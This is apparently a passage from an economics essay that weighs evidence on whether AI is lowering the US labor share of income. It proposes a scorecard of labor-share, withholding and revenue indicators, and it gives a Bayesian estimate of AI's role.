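Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that the AI boom would lower labor's share of income even if AI never replaced anyone. He sets out the steps in two earlier essays. As he explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), when an economy is near full employment, a surge of borrowing by one group raises interest rates and leaves less money for others. Data centers are therefore displacing other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. Since data centers employ very few people, demand for labor falls.

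According to Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), a typical data center campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people. The average US worker works with about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money spread across other industries would support more than 10,000 jobs. Companies may spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032, which by Krugman's estimate would employ ten million fewer people than the same capital elsewhere. Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly or even fall after inflation, but does not expect unemployment to rise by ten million.

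The ten million figure is probably too high. Much of the investment that data centers displace is in housing, which provides construction work but few permanent jobs once the houses are built. Some of the money for data centers also comes from abroad, which leaves more American savings for other industries. The argument also depends on full employment, which looks less certain when hiring is weak.

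Even if wages fall, the labor share need not. Scarcer capital becomes more expensive, and what happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The formula from the discussion of cheaper machinery shows the effect of a 10 percent rise in the cost of capital relative to wages, starting from a labor share of 60 percent:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share afterward, percent |
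|---|---|
| 0.65 | 59.2 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 1.25 | 60.6 |

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1, which supports Krugman. But the same estimates imply that cheaper machinery raised the labor share in past decades. Anyone who blames a falling labor share on cheap computers in the past and on expensive capital now has to explain why the elasticity changed.

The best signs of this route are falling investment outside AI, high interest rates, and slow wage growth in industries that need buildings and machines. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs would not detect it, because higher interest rates slow wage growth for nurses and programmers alike. The broad fall that Audoly describes fits this pattern, but it began before the boom.

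Imports affect when the boom shows up in the statistics. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server adds to investment and subtracts the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change when it arrives, but the buyer can deduct its cost from taxable profit right away. Corporate tax receipts therefore fall first, and the gross labor share falls later, as the server earns income and wears out. A fall in corporate receipts while the labor share holds steady may be a sign of the boom's early stage.

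### Pay in shares as a mask

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which are taxed on their market value on the day they vest. If AI stocks rise, these employees owe more tax for the same work, and the extra revenue can hide job losses elsewhere.

Suppose a region has 1,000 office workers who earn $70,000 each and 20 AI engineers who earn $1 million each. AI then replaces 100 of the office workers, and rising share prices add $210,000 to each engineer's pay. The table applies the 2026 federal tax rates for single people.

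| | Before | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,020 | 920 |
| Total pay, $ million | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Median pay | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Federal taxes on pay, $ million | 24.86 | 24.85 |

Tax revenue hardly changes when a tenth of the jobs disappear, because the treasury collects about 41 cents of each extra dollar the engineers earn and loses only about 25 cents of each dollar the office workers used to earn. Median pay doesn't reflect the job losses either, since it covers only people who still have jobs. Total pay falls by 3 percent, less than half of what the office workers lost. If share prices then fall back, tax revenue immediately drops by 7 percent, and the drop looks like a stock market problem even though the jobs disappeared earlier.

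The ADP records contain base salaries but not bonuses or shares, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn are largest in the most exposed, high-paid occupations. Their finding that pay has hardly responded to AI therefore leaves out the part of pay that may have changed most.

Employers withhold income tax on share pay at a flat 22 percent until it passes $1 million in a year. Many engineers owe more than that and pay the rest with their tax returns the following spring. A share boom can therefore raise withheld taxes in one fiscal year and other income tax payments in the next.

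Three comparisons help show what total receipts can obscure. An analyst can divide withheld taxes by the number of people on payrolls. A sharp rise in tax per worker while jobs stagnate suggests that a few people's pay is driving receipts. Subtracting pay at the largest AI companies, where state payroll records allow it, shows what happened to everyone else's pay. Comparing receipts with share prices shows how much revenue a market fall would remove.

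California is the best place to apply these checks. Many of the largest AI companies are there, and the state taxes both stock pay and capital gains as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3 percent. The ADP data also show the steepest losses in the West, where employment of the most exposed young workers has fallen about 21 percent since November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from unemployment claims that exposed, college-educated Californians face higher rates of layoffs. A state budget office could therefore see strong income tax receipts while entry-level jobs disappear, so it should compare its withholding figures with the state's job counts and unemployment claims.

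## Combining the series into a warning

An analyst who watches many series without a fixed rule will eventually see an alarming one. If eight series each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 34 percent. The choice of starting year leaves even more room for error. The latest fall in compensation's share of gross domestic income (GDI) crosses the 3-point threshold when measured from 2021, but not from 2022.

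Settling the rule before new data arrive removes most of this freedom. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the event to warn of.
2. Pick one main series for it.
3. Add cross-checks that draw on different records.
4. Fix the threshold, the comparison period and how long a signal must last.
5. When the main series crosses its threshold, run the tests for rival causes.

### Choosing the event and the series

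A finance ministry cares most about a revenue shortfall, but receipts move too late to warn of one. It should therefore watch for a shift in the tax base, using compensation's share of GDI as its main series and receipts as confirmation. Someone who worries that states will stop needing their citizens should watch the revenue mix instead.

A cross-check is useful only if it could differ from the main series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) labor share, unit labor costs and the pay-output gap come from nearly the same data on pay and output, so together they should count as one vote. Profits belong in the same group because a fall in one share of income has to appear as a rise in another, though they help show whether the income went to owners or to depreciation. Withheld taxes come from employers' deposits with the Treasury, and counts of jobs by AI exposure come from payroll records,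 so each can count as a separate vote.

Requiring two series to agree before issuing a warning means missing more real shifts. Suppose the main series has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and would catch 90 percent of real shifts, while an independent cross-check has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and would catch 80 percent. Requiring both would lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent but would catch only 72 percent of real shifts.

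| Alarm sounds when | Chance of a false alarm, percent | Real shifts caught, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Main series alone crosses its threshold | 5 | 90 |
| Either series crosses | 14.5 | 98 |
| Both series cross | 0.5 | 72 |

A budget office can open an inquiry when either series signals a warning, since an inquiry costs little, and wait until both do before asking a legislature to rewrite the tax code.

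### The scorecard

To detect the base shift, the analyst compares compensation's share of GDI over a full year with its share five years earlier. A fall of at least 3 points is a provisional warning, which becomes firm if the fall is still at least 3 points a year later. By then the comparison year has also moved forward, so a single odd year such as 2021 can't keep a warning going for long. If the share moves at random, with quarterly changes of the usual size, about half of chance warnings disappear within that year. A real decline of a point a year would still meet the threshold.

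The revenue-mix line is withheld taxes as a percentage of federal receipts, excluding customs duties and counting corporate tax at the level the old law would have raised. There is no agreed threshold, but a fall of 5 points over five years is reasonable. In the invented economy that produces 1,000 a year, the labor share would have to fall by about 6 points to cause this, which is twice the budget threshold. A 5-point fall is also three times the swing that the 2025 tax law caused in the uncorrected series.

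The scorecard gives the cause a line of its own, because a government may need to respond to a base shift before anyone can explain it. A simple formula estimates how much of the fall to attribute to AI:

AI's part of the fall = exposed industries' share of output × extra fall in their labor share

If the industries most exposed to AI produce half of output, and their labor share falls by 4 points more than that of other industries, AI accounts for about 2 points of the fall in the national labor share. AI is the main cause if it accounts for at least half of that fall. This estimate is too low if AI also slows wage growth in the other industries.

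| Line | Main series | First published | Threshold | Known false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base shift | Compensation's share of GDI | About 8 weeks after most quarters, with the full year in the following spring | 3 points below five years earlier, and still so a year later | A pandemic base year, tariffs, short-lived computers |
| Revenue-mix shift | Withheld taxes as a share of receipts, without customs and at old corporate tax law | About 10 days after each month | 5 points below five years earlier, and still so a year later | New investment deductions, capital gains, postponed deadlines |
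| Revenue shortfall | Total receipts relative to GDP, corrected for tax law and the business cycle | Each October, for the fiscal year | Half a percent of GDP for a full year | Tax cuts, tariff refunds, a jump in measured GDP like Ireland's |
| Cause | Labor share in exposed industries compared with others, with young workers' jobs as an early sign | Monthly for jobs, much later for industry accounts | AI explains at least half of the fall | Trends that began before companies adopted AI, relabeled owners' pay, differences in education |

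Analysts should take every figure in a comparison from the same vintage.

### Earlier tests and forecasts

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) proposes the best-known set of indicators of this kind, though it tests for a much larger event than revenue decoupling, which is whether computers are about to make economic growth explode. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital (computers and software) and other inputs. If it is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent as computing gets cheaper, and growth accelerates because computers help produce more computers. If it is below 1, labor and materials become the bottleneck.

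| Nordhaus's test | Result | Time until a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth accelerating | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | About 100 years |
| Ratio of capital to output rising ever faster | Negative | |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive | More than 100 years |
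| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reached when capital received about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and extending that trend put the date around 2100. He counted all income other than compensation as capital income, as the BLS labor share implicitly does. By that measure, capital's share is now 47.3 percent, and at the same pace it would still reach 80 percent in about 2096. At the past year's pace of 1.2 points, it would reach 80 percent in 27 years. One year is far too short a basis for a forecast, but the difference shows how unreliable such dates are.

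The test for accelerating productivity is less clearly negative than it was. Output per hour has grown faster since late 2019 than the 1.5 percent a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics records for 2007 to 2019, but the recent pace is only about the long-run average.

Nordhaus's threshold is of little use to a treasury because, with a 15-point gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, a labor share of 20 percent would reduce revenue by almost 5 percent of output a year, about ten times the loss treated here as serious. His method is more useful. He derived each test from a stated model and, for each positive result, asked how far away the event was. His simulation also shows why rising pay is not reassuring, since wages grow very rapidly even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

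Forecasts offer a closer benchmark. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. They described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

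| | 2025 baseline | Slow, 2030 | Moderate, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, percent | | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 | |
| Labor share, percent | 55.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Growth in output per hour, percent a year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The baseline closely matches the BLS share for early 2025, so the economists were probably forecasting that series. The share falls by more than 3 points only in the rapid scenario. The actual share has already dropped below the slow and moderate forecasts for 2030. By March 2026, within weeks of the end of the survey, it had also fallen below the economists' overall forecast of 54.3 percent.

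The other forecasts make AI a less likely explanation. In the rapid scenario, productivity grows by 3.2 percent a year and labor force participation drops to 59.3 percent. Productivity has grown at a rate between the slow and moderate forecasts, and participation was still 62 percent in February 2026. If AI were lowering the labor share as fast as in the rapid scenario, productivity should also be growing faster, unless AI were replacing workers without saving much money.

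The forecasts also suggest that unemployment would make a poor main series. The economists expected it to reach only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, 1 point higher than in the slow one, while the labor share fell by 3.5 points.

An analyst also cannot substitute AI benchmarks for economic data. Karger and colleagues found that the pace of AI progress accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts. Most of the rest came from uncertainty about what would happen to the economy at any given level of AI.

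### A worked probability

Bayes' rule turns a set of indicators into a probability. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability before seeing the new evidence, and converts it to odds by dividing it by the probability of the opposite. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

There is a 10 percent prior probability that AI is lowering the US labor share by about 1 point a year, fast enough to cross the budget threshold in about three years. This is a little below the 14 percent that economists gave the rapid scenario, because that scenario describes 2030 and the median forecast for it has the labor share falling more slowly, by 0.7 points a year. Anyone who thinks AI has advanced faster since February than those economists expected would have reason to use a higher prior.

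The first piece of evidence is the BLS share, which fell by 1.2 points over the past year to a record low. The record itself means little, because a series that starts the year at its record low and then moves at random has a 73 percent chance of setting a new low in at least one of the next four quarters. The size of the fall is more informative. The share ordinarily declines by 0.15 points a year, and its yearly changes typically spread about 1 point around that. A fall of at least 1.2 points would therefore happen in about 15 percent of years without the AI effect and 42 percent of years with it, a ratio of 2.8.

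The second is the pay-output gap of 1.7 percent. A gap at least that wide would appear in about 28 percent of years without the AI effect and 60 percent with it, so its ratio is 2.1 when taken alone. But once the analyst knows how far the labor share fell, the gap adds only a comparison of two price indexes, which has little to do with AI, so its ratio should then be about 1.

The third is the weak result from comparisons of exposed and unexposed workers. Young people have lost ground in exposed jobs, but studies of the whole workforce find little effect. Suppose this result would appear 40 percent of the time if AI were moving a point of income a year, and 80 percent of the time if it were not. These two numbers are judgments, and their ratio is 0.5.

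| Evidence | Ratio if counted as independent | Probability, percent | Ratio allowing for overlap | Probability, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 10 | | 10 |
| Labor share down 1.2 points to a record low | 2.8 | 24 | 2.8 | 24 |
| Wide pay-output gap | 2.1 | 40 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Weak exposure result | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 13 |

Counting the pay-output gap as independent evidence nearly doubles the final probability, from 13 to 25 percent. Also counting the record low in compensation's share of GDI as a separate finding, with its own likelihood ratio of 2.8, would raise it to 48 percent. Newspapers reported all of these within a few weeks of each other, so readers could easily mistake what is mostly one fact for mounting evidence.

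The final estimate depends more on the prior than on the evidence. After adjusting for the overlap between them, the three findings together raise the odds by a factor of only 1.4. Someone who starts at 5 percent ends at 7, and someone who starts at 25 percent ends at 32. Better data on labor shares in exposed industries would change the estimate more than another record low would, because a clear result could raise or lower the odds several-fold.

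### The United States at the end of 2026

| Line | Latest reading | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base shift | 49.6 percent of GDI in the third quarter, with the full year on track to end below 50, against 53.0 in 2021 | A 3-point fall | Provisional warning likely in spring 2027 |
| Revenue-mix shift | Withheld taxes down 0.4 to 1.0 points as a share of receipts over a year, at old corporate tax law | A 5-point fall over five years | No warning |
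| Revenue shortfall | Receipts down from about 17.1 to 16.8 percent of GDP, mostly because of tax cuts | A fall of 0.5 percent of GDP after corrections | No warning |
| Cause | AI's effect on young workers' pay explains at most 0.5 of the 2.1-point fall in compensation's share since 2022 | At least half of the fall | Not shown |

The base-shift line deserves to be taken seriously. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a November speech that the decline in labor's share sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep in the past year. Barr accepted that changes in how statisticians divide income explain part of it, but found a downward trend even after adjustments. Daco, who doubts that AI has caused much of the decline, told Roytburg that labor's share could fall below 50 percent.

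The rise in profits suggests that the income went to owners. Corporate earnings reached $4.42 trillion in the third quarter, or 13.37 percent of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They grew by 23 percent over a year while nominal GDP grew by 6 percent, which implies that their share of GDP rose by about 1.8 points.

Tariff refunds might explain some of the drop in labor's share. If statisticians counted the whole $145 billion as profit in one quarter, it would appear as $580 billion at an annual rate, or about 70 percent of the year's rise in earnings. It could also have lowered compensation's share of GDI by up to 0.9 points. This is an extreme case because the Treasury began paying refunds in May and spread them over several months. The BLS share, which does not depend on measured profits, also fell by 0.5 points in the third quarter, so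 the refunds probably do not account for the whole drop.

The main reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in the labor share is that much of it came before companies used generative AI. Barr dates its start to 2001. Phillips reports that Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations was unusually high through early 2026, but that it had moved to a higher level around the pandemic. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which models AI's effects on the economy and the climate, cites a 2025 estimate that AI may have reduced the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 points. Even the upper figure is smaller than an ordinary quarterly fluctuation and about a seventh of the fall since 2022.

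Tax receipts also show little sign of a warning, though they offer only limited reassurance. CBO attributes the 4 percent rise in withheld taxes through May to growth in wages and salaries, but that growth does not rule out a shift in the tax base away from labor. Consumer prices rose 3.5 percent over the latest year, so withheld taxes barely grew after inflation. Withheld taxes also grew about 2 percentage points more slowly than the economy, although the periods don't match exactly. That gap is roughly a third of what a 3-point fall in the labor share would cause.

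In the revenue-mix series, withheld taxes rose from 70.7 to 72.3 percent of receipts other than customs duties in the eight months to May. If corporate receipts had grown by 5 to 15 percent under the old law, the share would have fallen to between 69.6 and 70.2 percent. A one-year fall of that size is well within normal variation. But a shift away from withheld taxes would make revenue depend on few people, because the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly three quarters of US wealth, according to Barr.

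Corporate tax receipts in the twelve months to July were $94 billion lower than in fiscal 2025. That drop is about 0.3 percent of GDP, the same size as the fall in total receipts. At the end of May, total receipts were only $45 billion, or 1 percent, below CBO's February projections, which already included the tax cuts.

Together, the readings support a warning about the tax base, but they do not yet support a finding about revenue or AI. The decline in the labor share is probably real, though tariffs, energy prices and depreciation explain an uncertain part of it. AI may have contributed to the most recent part of the decline, but on this evidence there is only about a one in eight chance that it is already driving a fall of one percentage point a year. A treasury in this position has good reason to estimate how much replacement taxes would raise and how long they would take to introduce,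 but AI does not yet justify requesting them.

BLS will publish its first labor share for the fourth quarter on February 4, 2027, and the full-year GDI figures should follow in the spring. If the 2026 average is below 50 percent, the provisional warning will take effect. It will become firm a year later only if compensation's share averages 48.7 percent or less in 2027, because the comparison year will then be 2022.
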